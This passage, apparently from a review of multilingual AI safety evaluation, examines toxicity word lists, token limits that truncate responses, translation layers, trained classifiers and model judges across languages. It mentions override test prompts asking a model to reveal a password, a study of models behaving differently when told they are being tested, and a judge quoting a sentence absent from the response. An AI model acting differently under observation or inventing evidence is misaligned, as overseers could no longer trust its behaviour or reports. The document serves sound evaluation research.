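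For simplified Chinese, 29 of the detector's 49 detections (59.2%) were wrong. If the detections were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 72%. They probably weren't, because the templates repeat the same description with many different nouns, and a single bad entry could have caused most of the errors. The 29 errors came from nearly 473,000 translations, so the detector's specificity was close to 100%.

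Bad segmentation or ambiguous entries could explain those 29 errors. For example, 二百五 literally means 250 but is slang for "fool", and a tool that finds it inside 二百五十元 ("250 yuan") has made a segmentation error by splitting a number. The entry 傻瓜 ("fool") is ambiguous because it is also a word used innocently in the phrase for a point-and-shoot camera.

The study didn't distinguish harmless uses of a listed word from matches inside longer words. Reviewers were told to reject a detection if the word was harmless in context, as "prick" is in "a small prick", but they had no separate category for a match inside a longer word and would presumably have rejected any such match too. Printing the characters around each of the 29 matches would probably show which kind it was.

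The Persian case suggests that ambiguous entries alone may cause a high error rate, since Persian puts spaces between words. But the comparison is imperfect because Persian writers often place an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, between parts of a single word. A tool that treats this character as a separator could match one of the parts.

In the checks on unflagged sentences, reviewers found about as many misses in Basque as in French, even though Basque is agglutinative and a list might be expected to miss many of its forms. This suggests that word endings don't always make boundary matching fail. The translators may have listed the common Basque forms. If so, a good list can make up for a crude matching rule, although the study doesn't test this for Turkish or Finnish.

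The 2.5% and 2.9% are shares of the unflagged sentences, nearly all of which contained no insult, so they don't mean that the lists caught 97% of the insults. The detector had flagged about 1% of the Basque translations and 0.2% of the French ones, so misses at rates of 2.5% and 2.9% could outnumber the detections. Misses are probably rarer across all the translations, because the team sampled the kinds of sentence most likely to turn toxic. But the reviewers ignored any insult that was not a form of a listed word.

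Detections are also less trustworthy when little of the text is toxic. The researchers ran the same detector on translations of ordinary informational text, where it flagged 37 sentences across the eight languages, and the reviewers judged 32 of them to be false detections. In Kinyarwanda, the share of false detections rose from 5.9% on the templates to 82.6% (19 of 23) on this text. A well-behaved chatbot seldom insults anyone, so its responses may resemble the informational text more than the templates, and most of the few detections could be false in any language.

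### Lists compared with a trained classifier

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compares ETOX with a trained classifier on speech in 30 languages. Annotators listened to short recordings, 20,000 each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of the other languages, and marked the toxic ones. A speech recognition program transcribed the recordings for ETOX to search. The classifier converts each transcript into numbers that represent its meaning similarly across languages, then uses them to estimate whether the transcript is toxic.

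On average, ETOX had an F1 score of 0.19 and the classifier 0.38. F1 here combines precision and sensitivity, and the researchers adjusted the classifier so that its precision was at least as high as that of ETOX, and at least 30% in nearly every language. The averages hide large differences between languages:

| | ETOX precision | ETOX sensitivity | Classifier sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 17% | 89% | 94% |
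| Polish | 12% | 88% | 79% |
| English | 40% | 31% | 67% |
| Turkish | 12% | 16% | 47% |
| Hindi | 6% | 1% | 79% |
| Chinese | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Urdu | 0% | 0% | 92% |

ETOX found none of the 140 toxic Chinese recordings in the test set and none of the 278 in Urdu. Missing spaces would explain the Chinese result, but Urdu has spaces, so the transcripts or the list itself may have been at fault. The classifier did poorly in Chinese too. Turkish and Finnish are both agglutinative, but ETOX had a sensitivity of 16% in one and 89% in the other, so a language's type alone doesn't predict how well a list will work.

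These differences partly reflect how the team chose the recordings. Outside English and Spanish, it used ETOX to find many of the candidates for annotation. More than 2,000 Polish sentences qualified because both ETOX and another classifier had flagged them, but no Chinese sentences qualified this way. ETOX can easily detect toxic sentences it has already flagged, so the test overstates its sensitivity in Polish and probably in Finnish. The selection also put many of ETOX's false alarms into the test, which lowers its measured precision.

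ETOX caught more than 80% of profanities but did much worse on hate speech and threats of violence, which often use ordinary words. The English list also performed badly on mild insults. It often matched "stupid" and "fool", but annotators seldom considered those sentences toxic. The annotators might set the threshold for toxicity differently in another language, even with the same guidelines.

Toxicity word lists miss even more of the harm that many safety tests need to detect. A polite, accurate recipe for a poison contains no insults, so ETOX would score it as harmless in every language. A low harm rate from a toxicity list is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't give dangerous instructions.

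### Word lists in 2025 and 2026

Developers of evaluation tools now often measure toxicity without word lists. The evaluation library from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, includes two toxicity detectors that are both trained classifiers. The software company Arize provides a toxicity evaluator that uses a language model to label the text and explain the label. Some measures still use lists. *Evaluating Bias and Toxicity in Language Models*, a Hugging Face tutorial, includes the HONEST score, which uses hate lexicons in several languages to find hurtful completions when a model finishes sentences.

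Lists also remain in use for detoxification, the task of rewriting an abusive sentence politely while keeping its meaning. A 2025 competition covered 15 languages and included a simple baseline that deletes every word on a multilingual toxic list. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, report its results alongside those of their own system and of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies ratings for politeness, preserved meaning and fluency:

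| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Amharic | Tatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 | 0.708 | 0.513 | 0.637 | 0.412 | 0.468 |
| Dang and D'Elia's system | 0.734 | 0.618 | 0.674 | 0.446 | 0.556 |

Deletion did far worse than the language models in English and Japanese. It roughly matched GPT-4 in Chinese and beat both models in Amharic and Tatar, which have much less training text. A word list can therefore compete with models in languages they handle poorly. The competition suits lists, though, because it covers only explicit abuse, not sarcasm or coded hate. Deleting one word also preserves most of the original meaning, which the score rewards. The politeness rating comes from a trained classifier, whose errors could favour some languages over others.

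Dang and D'Elia's software still uses a word list to mark the explicit insults in each sentence, then passes them to a language model, which rewrites the sentence. A missed insult does less damage than it would with a list alone, because the model also reads the sentence and may notice the insult. But the researchers found regional slang that the system had overlooked, and they recommend updating lists continually and detecting disguised spellings such as "f@ck".

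Content moderators also use word lists as blocklists, which reject a message or send it for review. Sightengine, which sells moderation software, says customers can add or remove a term very quickly. It also warns that lists miss many words, especially in less widely used languages, citing an open-source Tagalog list that has only 97 entries and lacks some variants. The company has a commercial interest in recommending more than a free list, but the lists in Meta's collection have a median of 143 entries, which suggests that short lists are common.

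Public lists also go out of date. *Negative words can be harmful*, a researcher's post about a widely copied English list and others like it, criticises them for including obsolete terms and ignoring context, so they block too much in some places and too little in others. Developers still maintain such filters. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists one for English, Spanish, Chinese, Turkish and other languages whose code last changed in December 2025. A tester who uses such a filter needs to check its matching rule in each language.

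## Token limits and cut-off responses

Even a detector that works perfectly in Thai can mislabel a Thai response if it receives only part of the text. Testers usually cap response length, and many classifiers ignore text beyond their own limit. Both limits are measured in subword tokens, and the same content takes more tokens in Thai or Telugu than in English. A limit that fits a complete English answer may therefore cut off its Thai or Telugu translation.

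### How tokenizers learn tokens

A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens. Its vocabulary comes from a large sample of text, usually through byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters or bytes, joins the most common neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) demonstrates it on the string "she_shakes_shoes". The pair *s* and *h* occurs three times, so *sh* becomes a token, followed by *_sh* and *es*. These three merges reduce the string from 16 tokens to nine.

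English usually makes up most of the text sample used to build a tokenizer, so common English words end up as single tokens. A language with little text in the sample gets few merges, and the vocabulary may lack some of its characters. Many tokenizers then fall back on bytes. An English letter takes one byte, but a Thai or Telugu character takes three. The word తెలుగు ("Telugu") has six code points, or 18 bytes, so it could take 18 tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports that single bytes made up 90% of the tokens when Meta's LLaMA 7B tokenizer processed Telugu news sentences, and 58% with Mistral 7B's, although both vocabularies have 32,000 entries.

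Combining marks also cause problems with token limits. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits words at these marks before forming tokens, as Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) note in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*. Byte-pair encoding doesn't merge across these splits, so a Telugu consonant and its vowel sign can never share a token.

### Token counts for the same content

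In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues, also in 2023, showed that this makes some languages more expensive to use and that models tend to give worse results in them. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) points out that both studies predate the tokenizers of 2025 and 2026.

Newer measurements show large improvements for Thai and Telugu. The table gives the number of tokens for translated sentences, divided by the number for the English originals:

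| Tokenizer | Thai | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.29 | 13.18 |
| GPT-4 | 4.03 | 8.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.36 | 7.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 1.84 | 1.94 |

The Thai ratios come from *The Vocabulary Tax* (Singkul, 2026). GPT-2's Telugu ratio comes from Churchill and Skiena, and the other Telugu ratios come from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), a companion paper by the multi-word tokenizer's developers. The two columns use different sentences, so they are better for comparing tokenizers than for comparing Thai with Telugu.

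For some languages, the token count depends heavily on the tokenizer. Serval found that Khmer took 2.43 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.32 times as many with Mistral's. Chinese took 5% fewer than English with DeepSeek's and 40% more with Mistral's. Token limits aren't comparable between models even in English, because Anthropic's latest Claude tokenizer used about 84,000 tokens for a text that took the other tokenizers 52,000 to 54,000.

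Tokens-per-word ratios can be misleading when comparing languages. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) counts any text between spaces as a word and reports that GPT-2 uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. Per character, the ratio is 8.8. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) advises using measures like tokens per word to compare tokenizers within one language, not to compare languages.

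### Two limits, two opposite errors

Suppose a tester limits responses to 512 tokens, and a model answers a request to forge a prescription with a warning, some background and then instructions. The English version takes 450 tokens. At GPT-4o's ratios, the three versions would fill these token positions:

| | English | Thai | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1–100 | 1–184 | 1–194 |
| Background | 101–250 | 185–460 | 195–485 |
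| Instructions | 251–450 | 461–828 | 486–873 |
| Share of the instructions within the limit | 100% | 14% | 7% |

The complete English response is plainly harmful. The Thai and Telugu versions keep the warning but lose most of the instructions, so a classifier or human reader would probably label them harmless. If 10 of every 100 responses follow this pattern and the rest are harmless, the measured harm rate is 10% in English and close to 0% in Telugu. A phrase detector would still count all three versions as successful attacks, because it would find no refusal in any of them.

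A limit on the classifier's input can cause the opposite error when the refusal comes last, as Vij and colleagues observed in Farsi. Suppose a model explains why pharmacists check prescriptions in 380 English tokens, then declines to help in another 40. A classifier based on Google's mBERT, which accepts up to 512 tokens, can process the whole response. Churchill and Skiena report that mBERT's ratio of Telugu to English tokens is 2.15, so the same response in Telugu would take 903 tokens, with the refusal starting after token 817. The classifier would receive only part of the explanation and would probably record compliance.

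These limits could therefore make the same model look safer in Telugu by its harm rate but less safe by its refusal rate. The second limit's effect depends on the classifier's own tokenizer. XLM-R, which developers also use as a base for classifiers, has a Thai ratio of only 1.06, so a Thai version of the late refusal would take about 445 tokens and fit. If the classifier also reads the request, less room remains for the response.

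Short texts fit within token limits even with an inefficient tokenizer. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting messages in 12 languages, found that an English-based tokenizer needed up to 3.1 times as many tokens for Tamil as a multilingual one. The longest message had 211 tokens, so none reached the 512-token limit, but chatbot responses are often much longer.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that some testers fix a limit on the tokens the tested model writes, and others on the tokens the judge reads. If the model and the judge have different tokenizers, the two limits cut the same Telugu response at different points. The paper favours letting the model finish and judging the full response, because this is closest to ordinary use.

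### Cut-off rates in safety tests

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026) measured the effect of changing the token limit, using prompts that combined English with Chinese or Spanish in nine configurations. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's responses, and the rate varied by 6.8 percentage points between configurations. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off none of DeepSeek's responses and 0.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, with no detectable dependence on the configuration.

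The 6.8-point spread in cut-off rates is larger than the differences of about 5.3 points that the study found in three of its four main comparisons of refusal rates, so uneven cut-offs could have distorted those comparisons. Differences in token counts between languages may not be the main cause of the spread, because Spanish and Chinese usually take only slightly more tokens than English. Complying also takes more text than refusing, so a model would reach the limit more often in configurations where it complied more.

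Most tokenizers need many more tokens for other languages than for English. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, tested two models in English and 11 other languages with a limit of 768 tokens, and report that the limit cut off more of the non-English responses. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, Bengali takes about five times as many tokens as English, so 768 tokens of Bengali hold about as much content as 150 tokens of English. Qwen2.5-7B's average harmfulness score fell from 6.5 out of 100 in English to 1.4 in Bengali, and missing text may have contributed. However, the model's refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts rose from 18.9% to 60.0%, so more frequent refusals probably explain much of the fall. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher harmfulness score in Thai (4.9) than in English (1.5), and cut-offs would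 be more likely to shrink that gap than to create it.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, set the limit separately for each model and language after a trial run. They sent 199 harmful requests in six languages, each with five different introductions, to see whether models behave differently when told that they are being tested. Despite the adjusted limits, Qwen2.5-72B's responses often ran out of room:

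| Qwen2.5-72B | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses cut off, all introductions | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| Refusal rate, plain introduction | 75.9% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |

The three languages with many cut-offs are also the three with low refusal rates. The token limit may have cut off refusals that would have appeared late in a response, but compliance could also have caused the cut-offs, because a model that complies writes longer answers. Distinguishing these explanations would require rerunning the cut-off responses with a higher limit. Cut-offs can't explain every difference between languages, since Gemma-3-27B reached its limit in at most 0.5% of responses in any language but refused 91.5% of the requests in Telugu and 71.9% in English.

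### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to raise the token limit. Arimbur and colleagues list GPT-4o's price in November 2026 as $10 per million output tokens. If every response to 500 requests ran to the limit, one pass would cost about $5 at 1,024 tokens and $20 at 4,096. With 14 languages and ten attempts per request, the larger limit would cost up to about $2,900. Most responses end sooner, so the actual cost would be lower, but the judge also has to read the extra text. If the judge's input window stays the same, the longer responses will be cut off there instead.

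No single token limit suits every model. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting in programming tasks, set a limit of 7,168 tokens, which cut off 12.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. For most other models, the share was below 1%.

A tester can instead scale each language's limit by its token ratio. For GPT-4o, a limit of 512 tokens in English would become about 990 in Telugu. This costs less than raising the limit everywhere, but the tester has to measure the ratio for each tokenizer, and a ratio measured on news sentences may not fit a chatbot's answers. The higher limit also gives too much room to a model that answers a Telugu prompt in English. Garg and colleagues' experience shows that even limits based on a trial run need checking.

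Reporting the cut-off rate for each model and language takes almost no effort if the software records why each response ended. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) had no such record. A later search found 110 responses without a final punctuation mark, about 70% of them in Norwegian and the rest in English. That check would fail in Thai, where even a complete response normally has no end mark.

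Discarding cut-off responses creates a new bias, because long responses are less likely to be refusals. If a model gives 60 short refusals and 40 answers, and the tester discards 20 of the answers for reaching the limit, the refusal rate rises from 60% to 75%. A tester could instead calculate the harm rate twice, counting every cut-off response first as harmful and then as harmless. With 20% of responses cut off, as in Telugu above, the two results would be 20 points apart, which is too wide a range to support most comparisons between languages.

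### Newer tokenizers and longer windows

For widely spoken languages, newer tokenizers have removed most of the excess tokens. Across 25 combinations of Indian languages and scripts, Arimbur and colleagues found that the median ratio fell from 4.98 with GPT-4 to 1.82 with GPT-4o and 1.53 with Sarvam-30B, an Indian model. But the ratio for Santali, which has its own alphabet, rose from 12.76 with GPT-4 to 13.72 with GPT-4o.

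New models also often keep old tokenizers. DeepSeek's V4 models split plain text exactly as V3 does, so Telugu still takes 3.77 times as many tokens as English. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models for Southeast Asia that are built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and keep its tokenizer. That tokenizer uses about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the developers' earlier tokenizer.

Because a tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, improving it for some languages can also make it worse for others. Retraining the multi-word tokenizer with more text from the 44 languages where it still trailed GPT-4o's put it ahead in 33 of them but behind in eight others, including Korean and Finnish. Tokens that span several words compress English and Hindi text a lot but Thai and Khmer text only a little, because Thai and Khmer have no spaces between words to merge across.

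Input windows have grown far more than token ratios have fallen. Churchill and Skiena list 512 tokens for mBERT, from 2018, and 131,072 for Llama 3. A 4,096-token response fits in a window that size even if the judge model's own tokenizer needs 14 times as many tokens. But older classifiers still have short windows, and testers sometimes set their own limits. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the judges read at most 4,000 characters of each response, a limit that allows far more content in Chinese than in English. In the main study, they read every response in full.

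## Translation, trained classifiers and model judges as replacements

A detector that searches for English phrases gains nothing from receiving a complete response if the response is in Thai. Testers can translate the phrases or the response, train a classifier to recognise refusals or harm, or ask a model judge for a verdict. Each option removes some assumptions about words and phrases, keeps others and adds new errors:

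| Replacement | No longer assumes | Still assumes | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the phrase list | that responses are in English | that a phrase keeps one form | unnatural or wrong phrases |
| Translating the response | that responses are in English | that an English detector suits translated text | mistranslations, translators that refuse |
| Trained classifier | that refusals or insults use listed words | that responses resemble the training data | scores that shift between languages |
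| Model judge | that refusals or insults use listed words | that one rubric suits every language | missed harm, missing or misread verdicts |

### garak's translation layer

garak gained a translation layer in April 2025. SnowMasaya (2024), in *multilingual machine translation*, had proposed the code six months earlier, and a garak developer who reviewed it called it "translation-based multilingual, rather than general multilingual support". The tester names the language of the model under test and sets up one translator for each direction. garak then translates its English prompts into that language.

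garak's *Translation Support* describes two ways to score the replies. garak can translate a detector's keywords into the tested language and search the original response. For classifiers from Hugging Face, which are mostly English models, it translates the response into English instead. During development, one revision added keyword translation and a later one removed the translator from the detectors, so a tester should check which text a given detector actually searched.

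Translating keywords does not solve the problem of changing word forms. Without context, a translation program might turn "I'm sorry" into ごめんなさい, an apology between friends, when the chatbot writes the formal 申し訳ございません. In Turkish, it might turn "I cannot" into *yapamam* ("I cannot do"), which doesn't match *yardımcı olamam* ("I cannot help"). The translated list could miss most refusals, and a tester who can't read Turkish might not notice.

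Translating the response into English reduces the problem of varied word forms, because the many Turkish ways to say "I cannot help" become a few English ones. Polite refusals are harder to detect. The Japanese ending *-kanemasu* might be translated as "I find it difficult to answer", which contains none of the usual English refusal phrases. A translator can also soften an insult or garble a dangerous instruction before the detector scores it.

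According to the layer's documentation, its sentence detection is also "strongly coupled" to English, so translation may drop text from long responses in other languages.

Another risk is that a model may answer in the wrong language. In code that the developers discussed during the review, garak compared the language of the prompt with that of the detector to determine whether to use translated output, without considering the language of the response. In the joint exercise by government institutes, Vij and colleagues found that one model answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. Unless another step checks for this, a translator set up for Telugu would receive English text, with unpredictable results.

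### Translating before classifying

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translating text into English helps a program recognise toxicity. The researchers combined five translation systems and nine classifiers into 27 pipelines and ran them on comments in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people.

The researchers scored each pipeline by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared the best translation pipeline for each language with the best classifier that read the original text. Some of those classifiers had learned from the same dataset that supplied the test comments, which gave them an advantage, and others had learned from different data:

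| | Original text, same dataset | Original text, other data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Arabic | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Thai | none | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Telugu | none | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Hindi | none | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages, and beat those trained on the same dataset in three of seven. Bell and colleagues conclude that translation is a strong first choice where no suitable training data exists. The Turkish and German results support this well.

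The evidence is much weaker for the South Asian languages. Both approaches scored below 0.5 in Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu and Hebrew, so they tended to rate harmless comments as more toxic than toxic ones. Four of translation's 13 wins come from this group. Scores below 0.5 from several tools suggest a problem with the data, such as reversed labels or a different definition of abuse. The five South Asian languages also share one dataset.

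Bell and colleagues also report that translation helps more in languages with more text on the web. These six languages are the least-resourced in that comparison, so the apparent trend could partly reflect their faulty or unusual data.

A high AUC in each language doesn't guarantee that harm rates are comparable across languages either. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a harm rate depends on how many exceed a cut-off. Suppose a classifier gives toxic comments scores of about 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Thai, and harmless ones about 0.1 in both. Its AUC could be perfect in both languages, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would flag nearly all the toxic English comments and almost none of the toxic Thai ones.

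### Translators that refuse

A chatbot used as a translator may refuse to translate toxic text. Bell and colleagues observed this with Llama 3.1 8B, most often for Thai. They then trained the model further on translation examples, which reduced refusals in every language. The retrained model translated every comment in the sample that people checked.

Retraining improved toxicity detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text on the web, but it could reduce accuracy in the others.

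A translator that refuses to translate harmful text can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 Thai requests and answers the other 40 with dangerous instructions, and the translator refuses to translate eight of those answers. An English refusal detector receives "I cannot translate this text" for those eight and counts them as refusals by the model. The measured refusal rate rises from 60% to 68%, and a harm classifier would probably find 32 harmful responses instead of 40. A tester can avoid this by checking the translator's output for refusals before passing it on, or by using a program that only translates.

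### Trained classifiers

garak includes a trained alternative to its list of refusal phrases. Its developers took ModernBERT, a general-purpose language model that is much smaller than a chatbot, and trained it on about 19,900 synthetic examples to separate refusals from other responses. The resulting detector, ModernBERTRefusal, can in principle recognise wording that nobody put on a list, including a refusal that comes after a long explanation.

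The detector is tagged as English, like the phrase list it can replace. A tester who runs it on Turkish responses has to rely on the translation layer or on whatever Turkish the classifier can handle. Even in English, the classifier may miss indirect refusals if the synthetic refusals in its training data mostly use standard templates.

Length is less of a problem for ModernBERTRefusal, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as the older classifiers described above. Even if its tokenizer needed ten times as many tokens for Telugu as for English, it could still take the Telugu equivalent of about 800 English tokens. By default, the detector cuts off any text beyond the 8,192-token limit.

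A classifier that officially supports a language doesn't necessarily work well in it. One toxicity classifier that Bell and colleagues tested lists 102 supported languages. Among the classifiers trained on other data, it did best on original Thai text, but its AUC there was only 0.57, compared with 0.75 in Turkish. A multilingual classifier removes the need for a separate tool in each language, but testers still need labelled examples in each language to check whether its error rates are similar.

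### The joint testing exercise

A model judge needs no special training, because the tester describes the task in a prompt. Vij and colleagues report the most detailed test of judges on multilingual safety responses, an exercise involving institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's institute ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages and used a third, unnamed model as the judge.

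The full English set had 699 prompts: 400 about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, 48 about private or sensitive information, and 251 that tried to override a model's instructions. People translated the prompts or corrected machine translations. The judge and human annotators labelled whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. For the override attempts, they instead answered a specific question, such as whether the response revealed a password.

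The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six languages:

| Japanese | Telugu | Mandarin | Farsi | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, the figure was 5% or less. These rates can't be used to rank how well the judge understands each language, because the prompts differed between languages. The override attempts caused the most disagreements in every non-English set that included them, but the Cantonese and Farsi sets had none. The Cantonese set had only about 150 prompts, but its annotator still described serious faults in the judge, such as ignoring the regional context.

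According to Vij and colleagues, disagreement most often arose when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted the warning as sufficient. One model, asked in Telugu how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, replied in English with step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics. The judge marked the reply as acceptable because it discussed ethics.

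The detailed Japanese results show a different pattern. Japan's institute compared the judge with annotators on 400 responses from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals the judge also found | 67 (44%) | 150 (67%) |
| Unacceptable responses according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses the judge also found | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
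| Refusals or unacceptable responses found only by the judge | 0 | 0 |

Of the 218 disagreements, 159 were refusals that the judge labelled as acceptable answers. Warnings followed by harmful content can't explain these refusals, because the annotators considered the responses safe. Only the other 59 were responses that the judge accepted and the annotators did not.

A tester who relied on the judge would have reported refusal rates of 16.8% and 37.5% for the two models instead of 38.0% and 56.0%. The gap between them would have been about right, at 21 points instead of 18, but both rates would have been far too low. If the judge missed fewer refusals in another language, comparing refusal rates between that language and Japanese would be misleading.

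The missed refusals may have more to do with the definition of refusal than with the Japanese language, since most of the outputs in this test were in English. The exercise's criteria required an "outright refusal", such as "sorry I cannot help with that". A judge that applied this strictly could decide that a reply steering the user towards a legal alternative was not a refusal, while an annotator counted it as one. The annotators could also see the judge's labels, and might have disagreed with the judge more often if the labels had been hidden.

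In Farsi, the judge missed explicit refusals unless they came at the beginning of the response, a fault that phrase detectors share. The Swahili results are harder to interpret because the judge overlooked a reply that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"), but overall labelled many more responses as refusals than the annotators did.

Some of the judge's errors were failures of reasoning. A French prompt told a model not to reveal the password "Delta012" and then asked for it. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge concluded that the model had kept the secret, and quoted as evidence a sentence that doesn't appear in the response.

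Other errors resembled string matching. In a Malay test, the judge had to decide whether a response discussed backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. The response described related ideas without using the word, and the judge decided that it didn't discuss backpropagation. A model judge can therefore still rely on specific wording, especially if the tester's question names a specific term.

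### A closer match with human labels

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the October 2026 study of prompts that mix English with Chinese or Spanish, found much better agreement. Its researchers sampled 185 responses from four models, and two people labelled them without seeing the judges' labels or the names of the models. After settling a few disagreements, the *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* team had 164 refusals and 15 responses with useful harmful content. The two judges were a Claude model from Anthropic and a Qwen model from Alibaba:

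| | Claude judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people on refusal | 182 of 185 (κ = 0.92) | 183 of 185 (κ = 0.95) |
| Agreed with people on harm | 178 of 185 (κ = 0.78) | 177 of 185 (κ = 0.76) |
| Refusals found | 162 of 164 | 163 of 164 |
| Harmful responses found | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Harmless responses labelled harmful | 6 | 7 |

These judges found about 99% of the refusals, compared with 44% and 67% in the Japanese test. They reported too much harm, with rates of 10.8% and 11.4% compared with the annotators' 8.1%, while the judge in the joint exercise reported too little.

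Better judges may explain much of the improvement, since the 2026 study used considerably newer models. But the task was also easier. The judges could consult the original English request, and their rubric counted deflections and warnings as refusals. The prompts were partly in English, and the other languages were Chinese and Spanish, which language models generally handle well. The study doesn't break down its 185 results by response language, so it's unclear whether the judges worked equally well in all three.

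The study's pilot shows how much a harm rate can depend on the judge. On the same Gemini responses, the Claude judge flagged harmful content in 6.4% and the Qwen judge in 17.4%, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful part of the request changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Comparing two conditions with one judge was therefore more reliable here than comparing rates from studies with different judges. Such a comparison works only if the judge makes similar errors in both conditions, which is less certain when comparing English with Telugu than when comparing two versions of a mixed prompt.

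A judge may also give no verdict. Before the main experiment, the Claude model checked whether 2,205 harmful prompts had kept their meaning in translation, and it returned nothing for 117 of them. Fourteen requests about chemical or biological harm accounted for 105 of these, and the study lost all 14 requests. A safety filter may have been the cause. If a tester's software counted an empty verdict as "not harmful", the most dangerous topics could have the lowest measured harm rates.

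### Consistency across languages

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers check whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on parallel texts covering 25 languages in total. The tasks were ordinary, such as answering questions, solving maths problems and summarising. Every answer the models judged was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have approved them all.

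Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance-corrected measure κ to more than two raters, and counted each language as one rater. The average kappa was about 0.3, and they conclude that language models are not yet reliable multilingual judges.

That figure makes the judges look less consistent than they were. If a judge approves a share *p* of the answers, two verdicts match by chance with probability *c* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When *p* is close to 1, so is *c*, and even a few mismatches produce a low kappa. The published figures allow a calculation of how often any two languages got the same verdict, as *c* + κ(1 − *c*). For yes-or-no verdicts on question answering, this gives:

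| Judge | Answers approved | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-4o has a much higher kappa than GPT-3.5 but gave matching verdicts less often. Llama's inconsistency is real, and so is GPT-4o's on maths problems, where its verdicts in two languages matched about 80% of the time. But every answer in the test was correct, so it can't show whether a judge misses errors more often in Thai than in English. The equivalent error in safety evaluation is missing harmful content more often in one language, and that error matters most here.

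The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappas between 0.20 and 0.55 for an unmodified judge on six datasets, none of them about safety. The judge's accuracy was between 49% and 74%, so it was often wrong as well as inconsistent.

Fu and Liu found that asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised agreement on question answering from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.32. Yes-or-no verdicts were usually more consistent than grades from 1 to 5, although safety testers may want grades for borderline responses. Larger models and models with extra multilingual training weren't reliably better.

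They also recommend a majority vote among three models. For yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was more consistent than the worst of the three models on four of five tasks, but more consistent than the best on only two. In *When Languages Disagree*, voting across languages raised accuracy by about one point on four datasets, but lowered it from 58.6% to 49.0% on a fifth and from 67.0% to 50.4% on a sixth. Using a single vote for all languages removes inconsistency between them by definition, even if the shared verdict is wrong.

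### English around the judge

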